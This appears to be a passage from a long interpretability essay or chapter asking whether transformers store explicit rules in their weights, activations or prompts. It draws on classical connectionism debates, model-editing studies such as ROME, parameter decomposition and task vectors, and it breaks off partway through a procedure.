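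### What a classical machine has to store

Connectionists in the 1980s often presented their disagreement with the classical view as one about explicit rules, which classical theories supposedly need and networks do without. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that this gets the classical view wrong. A classical machine operates on structured symbols. These data structures have to be explicit, but the program doesn't, because a designer can build all of it into the wiring if the machine never needs to examine or modify it.

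For example, an engineer could replace the seven-cell program for exclusive-or and its interpreter with a circuit that subtracts one bit from the other, tests whether the result is zero and outputs the answer. The accumulator would still hold an explicit number, but no part of the machine would store the instructions.

A network can be classical without having explicit rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that if some mental process did read explicit rules, that would be evidence against connectionism, because connectionist networks by definition can't encode rules and have no executive to apply them. In a footnote, they make one exception, for networks that implement a classical machine. Training might produce such a network, so we can't infer what is inside a transformer from their 1988 definition of connectionism.

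Every machine, however, must have some rules built in. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare the argument for this with a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". Achilles starts from two premises, (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He concludes (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why anyone who accepts them must also accept Z. Achilles adds a premise, (C) "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise accepts C too, but asks why anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. Achilles then needs another premise, and so on forever. Adding premises never yields the conclusion, because someone still has to draw it.

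Like Carroll's premises, a stored order such as "If the accumulator holds zero, go to cell 6" has no effect unless something acts on it. Adding an eighth order, "carry out the order in cell 3", would not help, because something would have to carry out the eighth. The regress ends only at a mechanism that acts without consulting an instruction. Every system with explicit rules therefore contains some processing that those rules do not produce, and finding such processing in a network is no evidence against a rule store elsewhere in it. The regress doesn't establish how much has to be built in, which could be a small interpreter or nearly everything.

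### Three places to draw the line

Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a network's weights as its "only form of memory". Chris Olah, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, classes the same weights as the program. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, sets out these parallels:

| Conventional computer | Neural network |
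|---|---|
| Program in compiled form (the "binary") | Weights |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture, meaning the layout of layers and operations that designers fix before training |
| Program state or memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron, or direction in the space of activations |

Olah argues that a network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by checking what it does with each. Programmers who reverse-engineer software face the same problem, so they study the code, which is finite. A network's weights are also finite, but they are unintelligible in isolation, just as `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes a car detector in an image-recognition network whose weights connect it to detectors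 for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Once we know what those detectors respond to, the weights look like a definition of "car". Olah also notes in the talk that programmers compile software from source code, whereas training produces the network's "binary" directly, without any source code.

The analogy also fits Turing's idea of replaceable rules, because the same architecture can play chess with one set of weights and translate French with another.

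Olah's analogy between weights and a program fits less well when we look for the interpreter. A computer's control unit does different things depending on the instruction it reads, such as subtracting or jumping, whereas a network's architecture multiplies by every weight. And "subtract the second bit" is the same instruction in any memory cell, but a weight of 0.7 means nothing apart from the two units it connects. Weights are in this way like the resistors in a radio, which affect what the radio does without being read by it. The analogy still serves Olah's purpose of guiding reverse-engineering, which requires only that the weights determine the computation and that researchers can split the activations into meaningful parts. But a "program" in this sense may turn out to be a tacit rule or a collection of special cases, so finding one is not evidence of an explicit rule.

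Engineers who run models often treat the weights as data instead. On disk, a language model is a file of billions of numbers, and a much shorter program loads them and does the multiplications. This division is literally correct for the computer that simulates the network, but it does not describe the network itself. A computer that simulates the weather also reads air temperatures from memory, though nothing in the atmosphere corresponds to that step. The division also explains little about behaviour, since a chess network and a translation network could share the same program.

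*On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (Smolensky, 1987) offers a better case for weights as data. It distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that connections can hold. Some connections turn inputs directly into outputs, while others only retrieve a memorised rule, which the network then has to interpret. For example, the weights that let a language model recite a rule of Latin grammar need not be the ones it uses to write Latin. Some of a network's weights may therefore work like wiring and others like a record, so the question of whether weights are program or data may have no single answer.

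The third candidate for the program is the prompt, with the whole trained network as its interpreter. A new instruction changes what the model does without changing any weights. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single transformer, with fixed weights, that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt and can write out intermediate steps before its answer. The prompt cannot just list the answers, because it is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs. But the proof relies on a transformer constructed for the purpose, like others that researchers have built to run a program given as input. It therefore shows what the architecture allows, but not that training would produce such a transformer. A prompt can also change what a model does without being a program, just as the position of a switch changes what a machine does.

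### Selecting a function and specifying one

The difference between a switch and a program is visible in a single threshold unit with one extra input, c:

`out = step(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 − c)`

Suppose c is an activation, which some other part of the network sets during the run.

| c | Output for 0, 0 | Output for 0, 1 | Output for 1, 0 | Output for 1, 1 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | OR |
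| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND |

The weights never change, but the function the unit computes depends on c. A researcher who patched c from one run into another would see the unit switch from OR to AND on every input, and might report having found where the network stores its rule.

The activation c can produce only four of the sixteen possible functions of two bits. If c is below −0.5, the output is always 1, and if it is 1.5 or more, the output is always 0. Every value in between gives OR or AND. No value of c yields exclusive-or, because a single threshold unit can't compute it, and none yields "copy the first bit", because the unit treats its two inputs alike. The activation therefore selects one of the functions that the weights already provide rather than specifying a new one.

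For comparison, a network could have four extra inputs in place of c, one for each row of the truth table. Nine fixed threshold units are enough. Four detect which pair of bits has arrived, four more combine each detector with the matching extra input by AND, and the last takes the OR of the results. Setting the extra inputs to 0, 1, 1, 0 gives exclusive-or, and 0, 0, 1, 1 gives "copy the first bit". The network can compute all sixteen functions without any change to its weights. Each extra input also has its own meaning, since it sets the answer for one pair of bits. Changing the last one, for example, changes only the answer for 1, 1. The four activations therefore specify a function, but only by listing its answers, so they still contain nothing that represents "differ".

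A switch with sixteen positions could also cover all the functions, so the difference is not only the number of functions covered. Each order in a computer program just selects an operation from those in the wiring, but the seven-cell program can do more than those operations because its orders combine. The same interpreter reads them one after another, so a new arrangement of familiar orders is a new program. An item specifies a function when its parts make separate contributions and new combinations of the parts work without further training.

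This suggests a two-part test of whether a network reads an activation pattern or prompt as a code or only responds to it as a switch. The first part is to change one piece of the pattern or prompt and check that only the corresponding aspect of the behaviour changes. The second is to present a combination that never occurred in training. If the nine-unit network had been trained on only twelve of the sixteen codes, it would get the other four right immediately if it had learned to read the code, but if it had learned twelve separate switch positions, it would have no learned behaviour for the other four to select. A function vector, such as a pattern that makes a model give antonyms, could in principle be of either kind, and the fact that it produces the task does not show which.

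### Data that turns into a transformation

In some networks, activations not only select a function but also serve as connection strengths. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such networks in the early 1990s, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) reviews the work since then. A "slow" network, whose weights stay fixed after training, computes changes to the weights of a "fast" network at every step of the input. Schmidhuber regarded a network's weights as its program, so the slow network was the "programmer".

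In the simplest version, the slow network turns each input into a key k, a value v and a query q, as an attention head does. It then updates a table of fast weights W and applies the table to the query:

`Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ`

`yₜ = Wₜqₜ`

Here vkᵀ is the table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in v times the j-th number in k. Starting from a table of zeros, store the value (0, 1) under the key (1, 0), and then the value (1, 0) under the key (0, 1). The fast weights are now

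`W = [0 1; 1 0]`

with the semicolon separating the rows. If the query is (3, 5), the output is (5, 3). Two stored associations have become an operation that swaps any pair of numbers, including pairs that were never among the keys.

Attention without the softmax function gives the same result. The query matches the first key with a score of 3 and the second with a score of 5, and three times (0, 1) plus five times (1, 0) is (5, 3). *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that this equivalence is general, because the two calculations differ only in where the brackets go. We can match the query against all the keys and then add up the values, weighted by their scores, in which case we would say the network looks up data. Or we can add up the products of values and keys and then apply the total to the query, in which case we would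 say the network runs the query through a transformation it has just built. Both descriptions are of the same function, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could favour one over the other.

Standard transformers use softmax, so the equivalence in this form does not hold for them. With scores of 3 and 5, softmax gives the two values about 12 and 88 per cent of the attention, so the output is roughly (0.88, 0.12) and is no longer a swap. The proportions depend on how the query compares with every key, so no fixed-size table can replace the list of keys and values. Irie and Gershman say that softmax lets a transformer discriminate sharply among many stored items. Without softmax, a list that grows without limit is still no more powerful than the table.

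The terms used in this research can suggest more than the mathematics supports. Schlag and colleagues call each update a "programming instruction", but the update adds an association to a table, and the network then applies the whole table to the query. No process reads the entries one by one and decides what to do. Updating the table is therefore closer to rewiring a special-purpose machine while it runs than to storing instructions in its memory.

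Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, extend the idea to transformers with softmax, by showing that the effect of a prompt is equivalent to a change in the weights of an MLP layer. Leaving aside the residual stream, let a be what attention passes to the MLP at some token without the instruction, and a′ what it passes with the instruction. If W is the MLP's first table of weights, the change is

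`ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (a · a)`

and then `(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′`. In other words, the altered layer without the instruction computes what the original layer computes with it. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) works out the details for current designs. In its tests on a Gemma 3 and a Falcon model, the patched model without the context generated the same tokens as the original model with it.

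This result does not show that a prompt reprograms the network. The algebra works for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, as long as a is not zero, so the result holds whether a model follows an instruction or ignores what it means. The weight change also depends on the token at which we compute it. A different token generally needs a different ΔW, whereas a program should be one item that works for all its inputs. And the altered network is never run in ordinary use, as Dherin and colleagues stress. They call the weight change "implicit" because the model produces the same output by a different computation. The result shows that we can move the line between program and data without changing what a network computes, so we can't use an equivalence of this sort to decide where to put it.

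### Four marks of a rule store

A better approach is to look at four features that made the memory of a stored-program computer a store of rules. The machine could select a single item by its address. An item had no effect until the control unit read it. The machine could rewrite items while running. And the same control unit read every item, including instructions written after the machine was built.

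The most important of these marks is the common interpreter, since without it the items might be just switch positions. The ability to rewrite rules matters less, because a program in read-only memory is still a program, and a system can consult rules it can't rewrite. But if a system does rewrite its rules, they can't all be in the wiring, which is why Fodor and Pylyshyn allow a program to be hard-wired only in a machine that doesn't need to modify it.

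Addressing need not be as exact as it was in 1946. In Smolensky's proposal, the system retrieves whichever stored rule best fits the current situation, even if none fits well. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a classical system can also use continuously varying quantities to choose among its rules, as expert systems that weigh probabilities do. So the graded matching of queries and keys doesn't rule out calling attention a form of addressing.

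An objection that Stephen Kosslyn and Gary Hatfield raised in 1984 shows why inertness needs a more careful definition. People who imagine the letter A over and over find it harder to imagine A, but not other letters. Kosslyn and Hatfield concluded that human memories are not passive entries that do nothing until a processor reads them, and compared them to invisible ink that fades by itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that anything physical does something of its own accord, and that this activity may belong to the medium and not to the thinking. So an item is inert in the relevant sense if it does not bring about *what it describes* until something reads it. A record of the order "subtract" can fade by itself and still be inert, as long as it causes no subtraction until it is read.

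| Mark | Weights | Activations | Prompt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can pick out one item | Usually not: each layer applies its whole table | Attention can pick out a position by its key, but not one entry within a vector | Yes, through the activations at each token |
| An item has no effect until something reads it | No: a weight acts whenever a signal passes through it | Partly: a stored value reaches other positions only when a query matches its key | Partly: the model processes an instruction on arrival, but need not act on it |
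| The system can rewrite items during a run | No | It can add to the residual stream, but not alter keys and values it has already stored | It can add text, but not change earlier text |
| One interpreter reads all items | The same arithmetic applies to all, without decoding | Unknown without experiments | Unknown without experiments |

By these criteria, the weights of an ordinary network are the weakest candidate. The main exception is the "mixture of experts" design, in which a small component sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks while the others stay idle. But each chosen block acts on the token directly, and no common interpreter reads its weights to determine what to do. The component that chooses the blocks works as a many-way version of the activation c.

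The entries for activations also depend on the design. According to Schlag and colleagues, a standard transformer stores pairs of keys and values that it cannot change later, so the list keeps growing. A table of fast weights has a fixed size and can hold only as many separable associations as its keys have entries. Beyond that number, retrieving one value brings back parts of others. Adding a new value also does not replace the old one. If we store a new value (1, 1) under the key (1, 0) in the swapping table, the query (1, 0) returns the sum of the old and new values, (1, 2). Schlag and colleagues therefore gave their network an update that first retrieves the old value and then adds only the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled by a strength that the network computes. At full strength, the query (1, 0) then returns (1, 1). This network can rewrite a stored item, but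 as with any fast weights, the item is an association that acts on the next query, and no process interprets it.

Prompt text does best, partly because it is written in a language. A model that works as an agent can go further than the table allows by saving an instruction in a file, editing it and loading it into a later prompt. If the model then follows the instruction, the model and the file together have a rewritable rule store. But the store is outside the network, so someone who claims on this evidence that "the AI stores and executes rules" should specify whether they mean the network alone or the network and the file together.

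### Rules that take effect at once

Whether the model reads an instruction as a program depends on the last row of the table. A relevant argument that predates language models appears in *Connectionism, Rule Following, and Symbolic Manipulation* (Hadley, 1990). Hadley objected that connectionists built each rule into the structure of a network, which then had to grow or be trained over a long time. But people can follow a rule with an unfamiliar structure almost as soon as they hear it. Hadley concluded that people have explicit internal representations of such rules and a general mechanism for interpreting them.

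Hadley (2001), in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, points out that English speakers given "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" and "Frog biffle biffle zarple zarple frog" can complete "Blicket biffle …" within seconds. They can't have practised this pattern, because English has nothing like it. Hadley also rules out rapid learning in the brain's connections, arguing that changes there take hours or days to produce a coherent new ability, and concludes that people must be combining skills they already have. Another example uses three made-up statements, Fiffle, Giffle and Kiffle. People hear that Fiffle implies Giffle, Giffle implies Kiffle, and Kiffle implies Fiffle. On learning that Kiffle is true, people without training in logic infer the other two.

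For a language model, the premise about speed needs no biology. Its weights don't change at all between reading an instruction and following it, so whatever is new must be in the activations. (For brains the premise is less secure. Irie and Gershman suggest fast weights as a model of rapid changes in synapses, which would give connections a role in short-term memory.)

But speed alone doesn't show that the network stores an explicit rule. The activation c turns OR into AND as fast as any signal can travel, and it encodes no rule. Noelle and Cottrell (1995), in *A Connectionist Model Of Instruction Following*, had already described a network that learns "by being told" through rapid changes in its activations, without requiring weight changes. We can infer from speed only that the new rule isn't in the slow weights. The stronger part of Hadley's argument is that the rule's *structure* can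 be new. A network can't have a ready-made switch position for every structure that a speaker might invent.

A written instruction with several parts is a better test of this than the "biffle" sentences, on which a system could do well with just a general tendency to copy earlier words. That tendency would be less help with an instruction such as "If the word has an even number of letters, reverse it; otherwise, add its first letter to the end." A model that follows it turns "lamp" into "pmal" and "stone" into "stones". If we change "even" to "odd", the answers should become "lampl" and "enots". If we instead change "first" to "last", "lamp" should still give "pmal", but "stone" should now give "stonee". Success on enough unfamiliar combinations would be good evidence that the prompt specifies the task and doesn't merely select it.

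Even then, the model may not be using the sentence directly while it processes the word. A computer can interpret a program line by line, or it can first compile the program into another form and run that without returning to the original. A transformer might likewise attend to the instruction's tokens at each step, or convert them early on into activations that guide the remaining computation. If a researcher cuts off attention to the instruction halfway through the layers, the model should fail if it still depends on those tokens, but should still perform the task if it has already converted them.

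## Looking for rules in the weights

The weights are the weakest candidate when judged by the features of a rule store. But they are the only part of a network that stays the same from one prompt to the next, so any rule a model has before it receives instructions must be in the weights in some form. The MLP layers are a natural place to start because they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

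### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each MLP layer works as a memory. Leaving out the thresholds, they wrote the layer as

`FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V`

Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The layer compares the input x with every key, applies a function f such as ReLU to each match score, and adds up the values, weighted by the results. These keys and values are fixed weights, unlike those of an attention head.

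Every MLP layer fits this formula, so fitting it is no evidence that a layer stores anything. For example, the ReLU network for exclusive-or fits it as a memory with two entries, neither of which means anything like "the bits differ". Both entries have the key (1, 1), one has a threshold, and their values are 1 and −2.

Geva and colleagues therefore examined what the keys respond to in a model trained on Wikipedia text. The model had 16 layers with 4,096 keys each. They picked ten keys per layer at random and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 passages. They found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. One key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television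 shows.

To interpret the values, the researchers converted each into a ranking of possible next tokens. They then compared each value's top-ranked token with the token that followed the passage closest to its key. In the first ten layers the two almost never matched. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5 per cent of the time, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance but still a small minority.

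Some entries in the upper layers therefore look like "after this pattern, predict that word". But a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's entries, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single entry. Unlike a computer's memory, which returns the contents of one cell, an MLP layer returns a weighted sum of hundreds of values.

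The entries have held up fairly well as units of analysis. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds them nearly as easy to interpret as the features that sparse autoencoders produce. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features.

### Changing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treated the layer's second weight matrix as a single memory instead of looking at one entry at a time. The researchers first looked for where a model recalls a fact, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing.

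GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues ran prompts like this again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring one activation at a time to its value from the run without noise. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve a subject's properties when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the prompt.

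Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one such association. The key k is the average activation inside the MLP layer at the last token of the name, over a set of random lead-in texts. An optimisation procedure then searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer without changing what kind of thing it takes the subject to be. Finally, the method updates the layer's second matrix W:

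`W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k) · k)`

C is a table summarising which keys occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The update is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so it can change an output only by adding a multiple of the vector Λ.

An example in two dimensions shows what this does to the rest of the memory. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and ignore C for now by setting it to the identity too. We want the key (1, 0) to give the new value (0, 2). It currently gives (1, 0), so Λ is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and

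`W′ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 2 0] = [0 0; 2 1]`

The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 2), and (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But (1, 1), which was not meant to change, now gives (0, 3) instead of (1, 1), because it overlaps with the edited key.

C is meant to protect keys that occur often. Suppose the sample text produces the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. Then C is [2 1; 1 1], and the formula gives W′ = [0 1; 2 −1].

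| Key | Before the edit | After the edit without C | After the edit with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |

This version preserves the output for (1, 1) but changes the output for (0, 1). No other choice of numbers would do better, because a matrix's output for (1, 1) must be the sum of its outputs for the other two keys. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room, but the entries are still not records that one can overwrite individually.

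In practice the damage can be small. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time, and did so for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer had the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Ordinary further training on the new statement instead reduced that figure to 40.4 per cent. After the Curie edit, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer.

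### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where the fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, gets right. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing linked it to a layer and how well an edit worked there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where edits are usually made, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

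Part of the explanation is that ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

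They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong edit in one can outweigh what the others contribute. In a stored-program computer, by contrast, writing an order into a cell that the control never reads has no effect. Causal tracing may still correctly show where information flows in the unedited model, but a successful edit can't confirm that it does.

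If other processes in a network use a stored fact, editing that fact should also change whatever follows from it, but edits do this poorly. Meng and colleagues report that their edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs its own edit. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested longer chains of inference with a set of questions called MQuAKE. For example, if an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. The editing methods they tried reliably changed the target fact but mostly failed on such questions.

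These failures may occur because the model, like Evans's phrase-book speaker, has a separate state for each sentence, but the edit could also cause them. ROME takes its key from the end of the subject's name, and a model that reaches the same subject through several steps, without reading the name, may never produce that key. So a failed inference does not prove that the unedited model stored the two facts separately.

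More recent work suggests that an edited fact also differs in form from a learned one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one form of a ROME update can reveal the edited layer, and uses the altered matrix to identify the edited fact's relation. If training stored facts in the same form as ROME does, an edit should be harder to detect.

### Whether an edited association is a rule

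*CounterMoral* (2026) extends editing from facts to moral judgements, mainly in GPT-2 XL. Its version of ROME takes the key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action. If a researcher uses an edit to make a model approve of "reading a friend's diary", that changes one judgement. To change the rule that people should respect each other's privacy, the edit would also have to affect cases it never mentioned, such as opening a flatmate's letters.

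An edited association has the form "if this key appears, add this value", but its condition covers a single subject, and the optimisation procedure fits its value to that subject. A rule such as "a landmark is in the same country as its city" applies to any landmark, including one the model first encounters in the prompt. I would therefore call the edited association a datum, closer to a row in the lookup table than to an order in the seven-cell program. Meng and colleagues did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, where general rules would matter more.

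Besides storing data, a weight matrix can conform to a general rule. The identity matrix in the example conforms to the rule "return the input" for every input, including those that nobody stored. The edit was supposed to add one exception to this rule, but it also changed the output for (1, 1). A program would avoid this by testing for (1, 0) first. A matrix alone can't do that, but a hidden unit can. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for the other two keys, so adding (−1, 2) times this unit's output changes the answer for (1, 0) and leaves the other two unchanged. A whole MLP layer can therefore combine a general transformation with exceptions, and someone who wants to know which weights do which has to analyze the layer's parts.

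### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

A weight matrix does not show how it should be divided into parts. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves a pair of numbers unchanged, is the sum of a matrix that keeps only the first number and one that keeps only the second. It is also the sum of a matrix that replaces both numbers with their average and one that gives each number's difference from the average. For the input (3, 5), this second pair of matrices outputs (4, 4) and (−1, 1), which add up to (3, 5).

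Parameter decomposition chooses between such splits by checking which parts the network doesn't need on a given input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the reasoning behind the method, which is that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts that must add up to the original. Each part reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. Small helper networks estimate each part's importance for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then shrinks the parts by random amounts, allowing less important parts to shrink more, and requires the output to stay the same. A penalty keeps the importance estimates as low as possible.

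The random amounts help detect parts that cancel each other. If one part adds something and another subtracts it, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A test that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts together would therefore miss such pairs.

The method, SPD for short, recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks. One of these used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, so it could not give each function its own neuron. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function, each spread over many neurons. The matrix leading out of them behaved as a single component that all the functions shared. An earlier method had split this second matrix into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute that result to a badly chosen setting, but the disagreement shows that a list of "mechanisms" can depend on the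 method, even in a network this small.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version, called VPD, to a real but small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. VPD also searches for the combination of shrunken parts that damages the output most. It produced about 10,000 active parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in the text. Many of the parts respond to recognisable things, such as opening brackets or forms of the verb "to be". Allowing VPD up to four times as many parts hardly changed the number it used, which suggests that it was not just cutting the same mechanisms into finer pieces.

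Some parts corresponded to mechanisms that span several components. For example, attention to the previous token depended largely on one query part and one key part, both spread over several attention heads. Ablating that query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in those heads. A search that treated each head as a unit would have split this mechanism up.

However, the reconstruction is far from exact. With only the parts that VPD marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did 12 per cent of the way through its training. A determined search also found combinations of "unimportant" parts whose removal wrecked the output.

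For the prompt "The princess lost her crown", six parts of the model were enough to predict "her" when all the other parts were turned off. The same six worked for "The lady lost her crown". But when the researchers also let the worst combination of other parts act, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. An account that mostly survived this test needed about 150 parts. The six are therefore a poor candidate for the model's rule for choosing the pronoun, because the model never runs with only those parts on, and it needs many of the others to suppress other predictions.

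Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one part by hand. It responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They replaced its output direction with the direction for the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This comes closer to changing a rule than a ROME edit does, because one change affects a whole class of context-dependent cases. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable example. A conventional weight update trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

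*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies the approach to Qwen-3-8B, which has more than a hundred times as many weights. It ties each part to the features in the activations that the part reads or writes, which gives another way to choose between possible splits. But the result then also depends on how the activations are decomposed.

### Training a network with few connections

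Researchers can also train a network to be easier to understand, instead of taking an ordinary one apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using models trained to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

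They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

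The researchers also used a circuit for closing lists to predict errors. The model decides whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute the average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the finding was not limited to sparse networks. In such a case, the weights show where the model stops conforming to the rule for matching brackets, and why.

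*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training translations between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model, the ordinary model became more likely to produce the other mark, but they describe these results as preliminary.

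### Whether the parts form a rule store

Goodfire, the company that developed VPD, describes a model's weights as its "source code". The parts do resemble stored instructions in some ways. A rank-one part has no effect unless its input has a component along a particular direction, and a researcher can remove or rewrite the part. But a part, like a single weight, means little outside its place in the network, and would generally give a different result in another layer.

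The quotation-mark circuit is the clearest case because all of its connections are known. It is a good candidate for a tacit rule, since one mechanism produces the answers for both kinds of string, but it is not an explicit rule, because each connection acts directly on the next component and nothing reads it first. Reversing the connection that carries the type of quotation mark should make the model close strings with the wrong mark, much as reversing the output weights of the exclusive-or network inverts its answers. To make the model follow an unrelated rule, a researcher would have to build new connections.

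These methods might also miss an interpreter if training had produced one. Parameter decomposition separates mechanisms by finding inputs on which the network doesn't need them, but an interpreter that read many different rules would be active on a large share of all tokens. In a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one contributor doubted that VPD could yet separate two circuits that are both active nearly all the time. The Python tasks don't help either, because a model can do them without following instructions. A better search would start with tasks that need an interpreter, such as carrying out many different instructions from the prompt. It would then look for weights whose removal stops the model from following any of those instructions but leaves its other abilities intact.

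## Testing whether an activation pattern carries a rule

A model uses the same weights to give antonyms and to translate into French. So if the prompt shows a few examples of one task, some pattern of activations must carry information about that task from the examples to where the model produces its answer. This pattern could work like an instruction in a program, which an interpreter reads, or like the activation c that switched a threshold unit between OR and AND.

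Researchers report three properties of such patterns. A pattern is decodable if a classifier can tell from it which task the prompt demonstrates. It is causal if inserting it into another prompt makes the model do the task. It is invariant if it stays the same and keeps its effect when the prompt's format changes. None of these properties implies the others, and even all three don't establish an explicit rule. The activation c has all three, since a probe can read it, changing it changes the function, and it works the same way for every pair of bits.

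### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) studies prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". It proposes that the model's earlier layers compress the examples into a single vector at the last arrow, and that its later layers apply this vector to the query, "Corn".

An ordinary run can't test this. The activations at the last arrow may already contain the answer for "Corn", and the later layers can still look back at the examples. Hendel and colleagues' procedure rules out both:

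1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →".
2. Save the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, without examples.
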